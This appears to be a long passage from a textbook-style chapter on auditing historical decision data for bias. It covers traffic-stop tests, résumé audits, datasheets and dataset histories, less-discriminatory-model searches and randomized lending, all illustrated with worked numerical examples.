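Grogger and Ridgeway's *veil-of-darkness test* compares traffic stops made in daylight with stops made in the dark at the same time of day, such as 6:30 in the evening, when it is light in summer and dark in winter. Suppose Black drivers account for 500 of 1,000 stops in daylight and 450 of 1,000 in the dark. The odds ratio is (500/500) / (450/550) = 1.22. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 suggests that officers use race in deciding whom to stop.

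Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of racial profiling in Oakland. In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (2020), Emma Pierson, Camelia Simoiu and colleagues analyzed nearly 100 million stops and found that Black drivers were less likely to be stopped after dark.

A null result is hard to interpret, because street lighting lets officers see some drivers at night and a car's make or age can suggest the driver's race. The mix of drivers may also change in winter. The test cannot detect bias in where a department sends its patrols, since officers in a mostly Black neighbourhood will stop mostly Black drivers day and night.

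### Paired applications

An auditor can also send decision-makers matched applications that differ in one trait. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks about 9.7% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names about 6.5%. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, write that Black applicants were about 50% less likely to get a callback, but these figures imply that they were about a third less likely and that résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks.

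Vecchione and colleagues point out that such studies cover only a "thin slice" of a process. In a review of more than 100 audit studies of hiring, only 13 followed applicants to a job offer, and those found substantial further discrimination after the callback. These studies also miss jobs that people get through friends. If a company's label is "hired", a test of its callbacks therefore examines only part of the decision that the label records.

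In many recent studies, researchers send each employer only one application and compare averages across employers. This can be statistically more efficient, but it cannot identify a particular employer that discriminates. An auditor of one bank's data needs the paired design, with enough pairs sent to that bank to separate bias from chance. Even then, the result describes the bank's present staff and rules, not the ones that produced its old labels.

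The early audits also depended on the people who faced discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, US civic groups and researchers designed studies together, and residents collected the data. Later researchers switched to fictitious letters and résumés, which gave them more control but no first-hand accounts. A practice audit needs such accounts because the files contain only what officials wrote down. More than a dozen interviews with people Rotterdam had investigated helped Braun and colleagues choose their profiles.

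### Blind relabelling

An auditor can check old decisions by *blind relabelling*. Reviewers decide the same cases again without information about the person's group, and the auditor compares their labels with the originals. If the new labels favour one group more than the originals did, the original decision-makers may have held its members to a stricter standard.

*Blind Justice* (2021), by Alex Chohlas-Wood, Joe Nudell and colleagues, describes a version of this for new cases. The researchers wrote software that removed names, descriptions and other signs of race from police narratives, and prosecutors at a large US district attorney's office used it when deciding whether to bring charges. Charging rates hardly changed, and the researchers had already found little evidence that prosecutors there treated suspects differently by race.

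That result rules out bias in at most one stage, since a prosecutor who can't see the suspect's name may still be reading a slanted police report. Hiding the group can also make labels worse. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap, Dallas Card and colleagues asked people to label tweets as offensive or not. The labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Whether to hide the group from reviewers depends on whether it is irrelevant to the decision or necessary for understanding the case.

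### Comparing arrests with reported crimes

Sometimes a second record covers events that the label misses. Defenders of risk tools often say that arrests for violent crime are a fairly reliable label for offending. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Riccardo Fogliato, Alice Xiang and colleagues tested this with police reports of violent crimes in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. The reports include victims' descriptions of the offender, so the researchers could compare how often a report led to an arrest for Black and white offenders.

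The comparison showed no consistent bias. The size and even the direction of the racial gap depended on the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence. An auditor therefore cannot correct a risk tool's labels with a single national figure, and would need to know which places and offences the tool's data cover. The comparison also leaves out unreported crimes and relies on what victims noticed about the offender's race.

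### Access, skills and time

Reading a list of variables takes little effort, as van Schie and colleagues point out, and a city can do it before it trains a model. Outsiders could not do it for Rotterdam until the city released the list. A genealogy requires someone who knows the history of the institution and its law. Few engineering teams have such a person, though published histories may already contain much of the material.

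The statistical tests need records of individual cases that show each person's group and how officials selected that person. Rotterdam's welfare systems did not record ethnic origin. For a planned successor to the model, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) proposed taking people's countries of origin from the population register. Only one data scientist would have access to this data, and only to check for bias. The assessment covered only the development stage and took from March 2022 to January 2023 to write.

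Outsiders wait longer. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam released its model file, which took nearly two years, and it refused to share the training data. Braun and colleagues got the data because the city had accidentally left real records in the code of some charts. An investigator with legal authority could also have requested the labels and selection methods, but would still have had to find former caseworkers who remembered how they used them.

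### Use, repair, relabel or reject

If the labels record the right thing and the tests find no difference large enough to matter, the institution can use the data. Rotterdam's data fail the first condition because they combine deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. The city could relabel them if the consultants' notes distinguish hidden income from a form filled in wrongly. Otherwise, no statistical method can recover the difference.

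The city planned to fix this in the successor by training it only on people selected at random in the previous five years. In the example with tips, this removes the 500 women neighbours reported, and the error rate for women returns to 20%. An engineer would need to know how each person had entered the file to make this fix. It would not correct any bias in the interviews. The city notes that consultants did not know how a person had been selected, but they did know the person's name and how well they spoke Dutch.

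The city also planned to drop every variable whose correlation with a protected trait was 0.3 or more. This rule considers one variable at a time, so it could keep many weak proxies that together strongly predict the trait. The model's selections would also have to satisfy demographic parity. That requirement would catch what the first rule missed, but it would also prevent the model from acting on any real difference in error rates between groups.

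How much the city would lose by rejecting the data depends on how well the model worked. According to internal documents, the old model was 50% better than random selection. With a base rate of 21%, it would find about 32 errors in every 100 interviews instead of 21. The assessment states that the new model would be more effective than random selection "by definition" because it would learn from random samples, but no training method guarantees this. The city last used the old model in 2021. By the summer of 2023, it had paused work on the new one and was choosing people at random. El Aazani and colleagues recommend that cities continue random selection even when they use a model, because the results can reveal whether the model has become biased.

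## What dataset documentation records and leaves out

When Rotterdam assembled its welfare data, it could have recorded much of what outsiders later had to piece together, such as how each person came under investigation. Researchers have proposed several standard forms for this kind of documentation. The best known is the *datasheet*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Electronic components come with a sheet listing their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and the paper proposes the same for datasets.

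### The questions on a datasheet

A datasheet has seven groups of questions, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. The last column of the table applies them to the company whose managers labelled applicants "suitable" or "unsuitable".

| Group | Some of its questions | What the answers could reveal about past hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, why, and with whose money? | Very little, since the answer names the engineers who exported the files |
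| Composition | What is the label? Is this a sample of a larger set? What is missing? | That some applicants are absent, but not necessarily why |
| Collection | How did the creators acquire the data? Who took part, and what were they paid? | Something, if the writer counts the managers as taking part |
| Preprocessing | What did the creators clean, remove or label? Did they keep the raw data? | Whether an auditor can recover the files that engineers dropped |
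| Uses | Could anything about the data's collection lead to unfair treatment? | A great deal, if the writer already knows about it |
| Distribution | Who may use the dataset, and on what terms? | Nothing |
| Maintenance | Who looks after the dataset and corrects its errors? | Whom to ask |

The questions are written for the person who creates the dataset. For a collection of photographs, that person probably made most of the important decisions. But hiring files existed for years before an engineer exported them, and no question explicitly covers who judged the applicants or by what rules. The engineer could therefore answer every question honestly without mentioning the managers who made those judgments.

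Gebru and colleagues do not present the form as a substitute for such an inquiry. They say that datasheets are not intended to track where data came from or prove what a dataset contains, and they expect each field to add its own questions. Those questions help only if someone can answer them. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapted the form for experts describing machine translation datasets they had not built, and warns that such experts will rarely know much about how the data were collected or processed. An engineer who inherits hiring files will rarely know much about their history either.

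Some related formats record more history. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) recommends a *data biography* when researchers cannot work with the people their data concern. The biography records who owns the data, who collected them, and why, when and how. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) documents the errors that each step of a research project could have introduced. It was designed for data from online platforms, but the same approach would suit a hiring process with several stages.

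### What archivists write down

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, turn to archivists, who have long experience of collecting other people's records. An archive starts with a mission statement about what to collect and a policy on where to look. Its staff then appraise each batch of documents for relevance, rarity and authenticity, and keep a record of their decisions. At the Hoover Archives in California, committees handle the first two steps and professional curators handle the appraisal. Jo and Gebru say such layers of review are unheard of in machine learning.

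Recording which data were removed is the most useful of these habits for a practice audit. At the bank whose head office delayed applications from four postcodes, engineers removed the withdrawn applications before training. If they had logged the removal, an auditor would have known these applications existed and could have asked why so many came from the same postcodes.

A mission statement would help less with a company's hiring files, because they are a by-product of its business and nobody can now change who applied. Jo and Gebru also recognise that full-time curators are expensive, that machine learning datasets are much larger than most archives, and that selective collecting gives a lot of power to the people who select.

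### Writing the history of a benchmark

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, propose studying existing datasets through genealogy, the method that van Schie and colleagues later used on Rotterdam's variables. They focus on *benchmarks*, the shared datasets on which researchers compare their methods. They ask how a benchmark's creators justified their choices, what conditions they worked under, how the dataset became authoritative, and how people in the field make datasets today. They think that once a dataset becomes routine, its users forget that somebody had to decide what went into it.

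*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021) applies its method to ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images that transformed research on image recognition. It traces ImageNet's roughly 20,000 categories to WordNet, a 1980s database of English words. ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures using those words, then paid about 49,000 workers from 167 countries, through the platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, to confirm what each picture showed. When workers disagreed, the majority decided. The creators did not disclose who the workers were or what they were paid.

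The history explains why ImageNet treats the content of a picture as obvious to anybody at a glance. It would be harder to show that different workers would have chosen different labels, because the study's sources are 15 papers, talks and articles, mainly by ImageNet's creators and other researchers. None are by the workers, who left few texts. A history of hiring based on manuals and board minutes would have the same weakness, since rejected applicants rarely write such documents.

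### Recording who had power over the labels

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, think that research on biased labels tends to blame the wrong people. Much of it tries to detect and correct the personal opinions of the workers who label data, but these workers are at the bottom of a hierarchy and apply definitions from managers and clients. The paper's opening example is Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. Facebook's algorithm rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans. Adding more Indigenous names to the training data would not have settled who decides what a real name is, or whether Facebook needed the rule.

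If a manager labelled people "unsuitable" because head office had told her to fill posts within a week, an audit that recommended training her to recognise her prejudices would leave the cause in place. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of data annotation for computer vision, likewise found that unequal power affects the labels as well as working conditions. It adds that knowledge of how people did the work is often lost when they leave, unless someone writes it down.

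Miceli, Posada and Yang also claim that data are always biased, because there is no neutral standpoint from which to call anything a distortion. An auditor should be wary of this stronger claim. If every label is equally a point of view, there is no reason to prefer one to another, but the researchers in the hospital study could detect bias only because they had a better measure of illness than cost.

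Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Data Production Processes*, asked data workers what documentation should contain. Over two and a half years, they held 33 interviews and five design workshops with staff of two outsourcing companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. The participants wanted documents that would inform them about the task, the team and the pay, and let them send comments back to the client. A datasheet can do neither if it is written at the end of a project. The equivalent in a hiring department would be a way for managers to note strange results from a rule while they were still applying it.

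### A sample entry for the hiring files

The entry below combines these ideas for the imaginary company. The facts in the last column are invented, but an auditor could find facts like them through documents and interviews.

| Field | Contents only | Contents and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,000 applications, 1,000 each from groups A and B | Many applicants heard about the job from employees. The company did not record which ones. |
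| Label | 600 "suitable", 1,400 "unsuitable" | "Suitable" means that one manager approved the applicant. There were no written criteria, and managers had a week to fill each post. |
| Features | Test score, college, previous jobs | Managers saw the college before deciding. Two of them remember favouring three colleges that few people in group B attended. |
| Removed files | Incomplete applications | 140 people who missed an interview. Interviews took place only on weekday mornings. Personnel still has the files. |
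| Known errors | None | Nobody followed up the 1,400 people labelled "unsuitable", so the number of suitable people among them is unknown. |
| Uses | Predicting suitability | Predicting managers' decisions. To predict suitability, first re-examine a sample of rejected applicants. |
| Sources | Personnel database | Database, hiring manual, interviews with two of nine managers. The bonus rules are lost. |

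Both versions are accurate, but an engineer who read only the shorter one would probably treat "suitable" as a fact about the applicant and use college as an ordinary feature. The longer one gives reasons to doubt both choices. It also states that seven of the nine managers did not describe their own practices, which should keep readers from assuming that the other two managers' memories represent a shared policy.

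### How completely people fill in the forms

Most public datasets have much less documentation than this. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked selected datasets from four repositories against a list of items that documentation should contain. Very few datasets had more than half of the items. On average, documentation was most complete on Hugging Face, the largest open repository of AI models, and least complete in the older UCI collection.

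Popular datasets tend to have more complete documentation. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou, in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), analysed 7,433 *dataset cards*, Hugging Face's version of a datasheet. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those nobody had downloaded. The section on social impact, biases and limitations was the shortest, at about 2% of the text.

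*AdaQE-CG* (2026) confirms the link with popularity and also finds that cards were less complete when crowdworkers labeled the dataset, with a correlation of −0.384. The paper suggests that nobody oversees such projects centrally. Documentation therefore seems to be least complete when many strangers labeled the data, even though readers then most need to know what instructions the labelers had.

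An *AI bill of materials* is a structured list of what went into a model. The newest figures on whether such lists identify a model's data are from July 2026, when *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* reported that only 39% of the lists for about 98,000 Hugging Face models included any dataset information. The share was 65% for models that cited a research paper and 35% for the rest.

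All these studies check whether a field has content. The shorter version of the hiring entry fills every field, so it would get full marks.

### Whether documentation is only paperwork

Critics worry that a company could fill in every form without changing its practices. Gebru and colleagues' experience partly supports this worry. When they tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped together, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections in the final version. They also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones on the advice of lawyers. They acknowledge that a datasheet can expose a company to legal risk, which gives the company a motive to write as little as possible about its past practices.

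Automation could make the problem worse. *AdaQE-CG* generates cards automatically, whereas Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to reflect on what they are doing. A program that summarises a published paper cannot report what managers never wrote down. In *Smart Data Portfolios*, Yalta and Yalta (2026) argue that documentation secures compliance with procedures but does not make one kind of data as fair as another. This holds for the hiring files, since even a perfect description of them would leave all 2,000 labels unchanged.

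The best evidence on the other side is an experiment by Karen Boyd (2021), *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. She gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they used it to solve a problem. Eleven also received a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The sample was small, and Boyd measured what engineers noticed and said, not whether their models were fairer. She also tested only a well-written datasheet.

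ImageNet's creators had been unusually open about their methods. In 2019, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen examined its categories for people, which included "Bad Person" and "Drug Addict", and released an app that classified users' faces with these labels. Five days later, the creators removed about half of the images of people. Public embarrassment probably influenced them more than any document did, but the critics could not have made their case if the categories had been secret. Outside critics cannot see a company's private hiring files, so an honest entry about them in the documentation will matter only if someone inside the company, or a regulator, has the authority to act on it.

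### How fairness researchers treat their own data

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 142 publications on fairness that used 36 datasets in 280 experiments. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used that information to test fairness.

The COMPAS data divide defendants into six racial groups. One review looked closely at 69 publications that used the data. Ten gave too little information to tell what the researchers had done with race. Of the other 59, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as they were. In 53 cases only two groups remained. Only the publication that kept the full data included Native American and Asian defendants as separate groups.

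Half of the 262 experiments that predicted an outcome did not clearly state which features the model used. Such undocumented choices can change the results. Nine publications used a dataset about a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, and between them they prepared it in seven different ways, for example by dividing customers into "young" and "old" at different ages. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them. The rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the average correlation was only 0.04 for rankings by equalized odds, a measure of fairness, so the fairness ranking on one version was almost no help in predicting the ranking on another.

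In another example from the study, ten of 22 publications that used the German credit data reported taking each person's sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it. Readers can find this mistake because the researchers documented what they did. Most of the publications in the study date from 2021 or earlier, but a check of papers from 2023 found largely the same habits.

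Documentation can fail to record how researchers used a dataset. Michelle Bao, Angela Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, also criticise the neglect of where the data came from. They argue that datasets about criminal risk contain many measurement errors, and that researchers use them as benchmarks without considering how police and courts work. A method that reduces a gap between groups in the COMPAS data may therefore have no comparable effect on real defendants. Sensitivity analyses of COMPAS support the claim about measurement errors.

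In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a replacement for Adult, another popular benchmark. The task in Adult is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year in the early 1990s. That threshold was at the 76th percentile of income for the whole US population but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, and moving it changes how unfair a model appears. Their replacement datasets, Folktables, draw on more recent census surveys and let researchers compare states and years. Simson and colleagues say the field has adopted them rapidly.

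Folktables is an improvement, and creating it required no audit of an institution's past decisions. But its labels are people's answers to a survey, such as their income or whether they have a job. Researchers cannot use them to test how a method performs when managers have overlooked suitable applicants, because the data contains no managers' judgments. They would need decision records with a documented history, and preferably a sample of cases that someone had judged again.

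### Text from the web

Language models learn from text that millions of people wrote for their own reasons, so an auditor has no single institution to examine. Jo and Gebru discuss an early case, WebText, which OpenAI assembled to train its 2019 model GPT-2. It contained 8 million documents from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three more votes for than against. OpenAI excluded Wikipedia and some parts of Reddit with sexual or offensive content. According to a 2013 survey, Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, urban and male.

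Suppose the web has 1,000 good pages about farming and 1,000 about video games, and Reddit users recommend 50 of the farming pages and 400 of the game pages. The corpus will contain eight times as many pages about games. This is selection bias, much like the effect of patrols on crime records. An auditor with only the corpus could not tell whether people write less about farming or Reddit users recommend less of what they write.

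OpenAI chose the rule for selecting the text, although nobody controlled the writing itself. In a practice audit, auditors could ask the company's engineers why they relied on Reddit, what alternatives they tested and who drew up the list of blocked sections. Jo and Gebru point out that the published description did not explain whether OpenAI had selected particular parts of the site or particular times. The company could answer such questions far more easily than anyone could interview the people who wrote the 8 million documents. Auditing the platforms would be harder, since moderators and voters also affect which text remains, but an auditor could start with the few sites that supply the most text.

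Provenance audits cover more datasets and record simpler facts about them. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, Shayne Longpre, Nikhil Singh and colleagues (2025) traced the sources, creators, languages and licences of nearly 4,000 public datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used ones came from sources that restrict commercial use. These restrictions went unrecorded as people built new datasets from existing ones. Information about how people made the original labels can be lost in the same way, and a licence audit will not recover it. Outsiders also cannot trace a model's training data if its developer does not name the datasets.

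Developers also pay people to write and rate examples for language models, often through contractors, so an auditor again has institutions to examine. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes a seven-month project in which ACMU (a group of African data workers) and the organisation PersonalData.IO mapped the companies involved. Members pooled what they knew from their own jobs, then designed a questionnaire together, adjusting details such as wage brackets to local salaries. A map made this way will miss companies where no member has worked or has contacts, but it can include subcontractors that a developer's documentation leaves out.

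The workers may also be the only people willing to describe the instructions they followed. Those instructions can change the labels, as they did in the hate speech study when researchers told raters a tweet's probable dialect. Unless someone had kept the guidelines, a person reading the dataset could not tell whether the raters had been told.

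## Judging fairness by present outcomes or newly collected data

A company could skip most of this investigation by testing what its model does today, or by collecting new data under rules it controls. Either may be cheaper than tracking down former managers, and the company can use either to answer questions those managers couldn't. But both require a standard for correct decisions, and companies often take that standard from the old records.

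### Questioning the model instead of the manager

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms are easier to examine than people. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why she preferred one applicant to another, and nobody can rerun her past decision with one detail changed. With an algorithm, an auditor can change one feature of an application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

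Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs. The *trainer* uses past data to produce the *screener*, which scores new applicants. People choose the outcome the trainer predicts, the features it can use, and the training procedure and its data. The screener follows mechanically from these choices, so any discrimination in it must come from one of them. An outsider with the same materials can run a separate training procedure, and if the result is much more accurate, the firm may have built a poor screener on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to keep their data and design records, which this check depends on.

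Their proposal still relies partly on history. They imagine a firm that trains its model to predict punctuality and says it values punctuality most. To test this claim, they would examine years of the firm's performance reviews and promotions, which amounts to a small practice audit. If these records show that the firm cared about other things, its explanation looks like a pretext.

An auditor can also compare a model with the people it would replace. Kleinberg and colleagues report that New York judges could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people before trial, with no increase in crime, if they had used an algorithm to detain the riskiest defendants. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine tenths of jail inmates, would have gained most. Someone could reasonably support the algorithm for this reason without knowing how the arrest records came about. But the comparison relies on an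 estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released, and it counts only recorded crimes.

Equal approval rates can hide unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out. The proposed test calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's group from these contributions. If its predictions beat chance, the original model fails. This standard is strict enough that a model using only a test score would fail if one group had lower scores on average, so someone would still have to decide whether using the score was acceptable.

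### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, so one may have a smaller gap between groups. A model that performs as well as the existing one but with less disparity is usually called a *less discriminatory algorithm*. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a firm can almost certainly find one with some effort, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

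The simplest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to train the same kind of model repeatedly on different random parts of the data. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, using three types of model on Adult, Folktables and US mortgage records. The gap in approval rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent.

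They also propose a rule for when to stop. Let c be the cost of training one more model, b the value of reducing the gap by one unit, and U_t the gap of the best model after t attempts. The firm may stop when

E[U_t − U_{t+1}] ≤ c/b,

meaning that the expected improvement from another attempt is no longer worth its cost. The firm cannot know this expectation, but it can calculate an upper limit from the models it has already trained, and show that limit to a court. Hays and colleagues used samples of only 3,000 people, and they expect retraining to make less difference with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

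People who sue a firm rarely have the data or computing power for such a search. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them to estimate the smallest gap a large model could have at a given level of performance. A claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the firm's model and of its full training set. Cen and colleagues have tested the method on synthetic data.

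Different base rates make a gap unavoidable only for very accurate models, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, so a firm cannot always cite base rates to defend a gap. In the hiring files, a model that matched every label would still be 94% accurate after equalising approvals. If the company's model is less accurate than 94%, base rates alone do not rule out an equally accurate model with no gap, though the available features might. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but that a firm with full information can efficiently find one close to it.

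All these searches measure performance against the recorded labels, and Laufer and colleagues explicitly take the dataset and the prediction target as given. This is a serious limitation if the labels are biased. Suppose that 400 people in each group were really suitable. A model that approved exactly those 800 people would make no mistakes and have no gap between the groups. But its decisions would differ from the labels for the 200 people the managers overlooked, so its measured accuracy would be 90%, compared with 100% for a model that reproduced the managers' decisions, and the search would reject it as too inaccurate.

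Output audits can also mislead for reasons unrelated to history. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran audits on census data that each recommended one of five training methods. Rerunning an audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample, changed the recommendation 54% of the time. One method, which adjusted thresholds to satisfy equalized odds, narrowed the gap between groups by making the model worse for everyone, reducing accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served subgroup.

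### Hiring tools that pass on average

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result of an output audit can depend on which decisions the auditor pools. The study uses data from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model for the position then scored their play from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

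An earlier study by pymetrics researchers pooled all positions and found no gap large enough to fail the 80 percent rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data. They then examined each position separately, counting a gap only if it failed that rule and was statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White applicants | Positions with a gap against the group | Group's applications that went to those positions |
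|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |

If Black and Asian applicants for these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most recommended group, about 40,800 more applications would have passed. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives an example of how averages can mask such gaps in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A tool that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs can look balanced on average. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official guidance on New York City's audit rule seems to allow pooling results across jobs in this way.

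The gaps appeared even though the games did not openly involve race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The true number may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and the researchers excluded positions with too little data. An audit of a single employer would also miss a pattern across employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

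The researchers found all this without studying any employer's past, so the study is good evidence for careful output audits. But they could not tell whether the gaps were justified, because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted it. To train each model, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success and random people from its database for comparison. The company had chosen to hire those employees, so the examples may reflect its past preferences as well as good work. An auditor could investigate this by asking how the company had recruited them and why it picked them as examples.

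### Lending to people the bank would refuse

New data can supply cases missing from the old records. In a version of the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the loan officer who interviews people without a credit history approves 300, of whom 270 repay. Of the 700 she refuses, 230 would have repaid, but the bank cannot see this.

Suppose the bank now lends to a random tenth of the people the officer refuses, which is 70 people, and about 23 of them repay. Each represents ten refused applicants, so the bank counts the 23 as 230 and adds the 270 repayers it already knew about. It estimates that about half of all applicants without a credit history would repay, instead of the 90% its old records suggested. In general, the bank gives a weight of 1/q to a person who had probability q of getting into the data. This removes the selection bias whatever the officer's reasons were, because the bank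 chose the 70 people at random. With only 70 people, the estimate could easily be off by eight percentage points, but it is precise enough to reject 90%.

If a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, as in the textbook's credit example, the experiment's 70 loans lose as much as 259 good loans earn. The 47 people who default may also damage their credit records. The bank could limit the harm by offering smaller loans, or by giving applicants who nearly qualified a higher chance of selection and adjusting the weights to match.

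Random welfare checks burden people who have made no mistake. Rotterdam found violations in about 21% of a random sample, so 1,000 random checks would include about 790 people whose benefits were correct. If the city's old model was really 50% better than chance, 1,000 checks based on the model would have included about 685. A city might reasonably accept the difference because random selection gives everyone the same chance of being checked. It could also reduce the burden by using a short interview instead of a home search.

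A random sample of applicants still leaves out people who never applied. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a firm so hostile to women that few apply. If the hostility also makes the women who work there less productive, hiring applicants at random would produce accurate records of their lower productivity, and a model would learn to predict it. The model could not be used to find out how productive they would be in a better workplace, so an auditor would have to examine how the firm treats its staff.

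### Judging old applications again

A company can also relabel old cases. Suppose reviewers use a written rule to assess a random 200 of the 760 people in group B whom the company's managers labelled "unsuitable". If 40% of group A is suitable and the managers recognised 90% of them, as in the earlier table of possible histories, the number of suitable people in the sample would depend heavily on which history was true.

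| Possible history | Suitable people among the 760 | Expected number in the sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Group B is more suitable, and the managers hide it | 240 | 63 |
| The groups are equal, and the managers are biased | 160 | 42 |
| The groups differ, and the managers exaggerate it | 80 | 21 |
| The groups differ, and the managers are even-handed | 27 | 7 |

The company could check its assumption about group A with a similar sample. This would give it an answer that its files could not, and that interviews with its old managers probably could not either. So if someone can reliably judge the applicants again, the identification problem is no reason to insist on a practice audit.

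But the reviewers' rule has to define "suitable". Kleinberg and colleagues point out that some police officers are good at making arrests and others at building trust with residents, so a department that selects for arrests will end up with a different force than one that selects for trust. New labels can also repeat an old bias. If the rule gives credit for attending certain colleges because successful employees went there, reviewers will overlook many of the same people the managers did. The company could learn of this problem from a practice audit.

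### Choosing the policy with the best results

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues argue for judging a model by its effects on people. For example, women in Broward County reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk tool that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. A court that relies on it may detain women needlessly.

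In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues apply welfare economics to the same problem. They argue that a planner who builds an algorithm herself should train it the same way whether or not she wants to help a disadvantaged group. In their view, even biased data are worth using if they contain some information, and her concern for equity should affect only how she uses the predictions. This is persuasive when the bias is known. But to choose the right threshold for group B, a planner with the hiring labels would need to know how many suitable people in that group the labels leave out.

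Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model how lending changes inequality over time. A person who gets a loan repays on time with probability π. If they do, their future probability of repaying rises by k, and if they pay late, it falls by ck, where c measures how severe the penalty is. The expected change is

k[π − c(1−π)].

People who are refused stay as they were.

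In the earlier example of disabled applicants, those with a steady work record had a 90% chance of repaying, and those with a broken one had a 40% chance. If c is 1, a loan raises the first figure by an average of 0.8k and lowers the second by an average of 0.2k. The group averages then change as follows.

| Policy | Non-disabled | Disabled | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only steady records | +0.64k | +0.32k | Grows by 0.32k |
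| Approve everyone | +0.60k | +0.20k | Grows by 0.40k |
| Approve nobody | 0 | 0 | None |
| Approve everyone, with no late penalty for disabled borrowers | +0.60k | +0.60k | None |

No common threshold narrows the gap, and the only one that keeps it from growing helps nobody. Removing the penalty for disabled borrowers, perhaps through a fund that covers their missed payments, does more than any change to the model. Zhang and Hosoi prove the threshold result more generally, and show that a policymaker who cares more about efficiency than equality may sometimes do best by helping only the disadvantaged group.

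This approach requires correct values of π, but not the bank's old memos. A bank that estimated π from biased records could lend to people the loan would harm, or refuse people it would help. The bank would also have to decide which consequences count. Default rates are easy to measure, and a bank might minimise them without checking whether its borrowers ended up better off.

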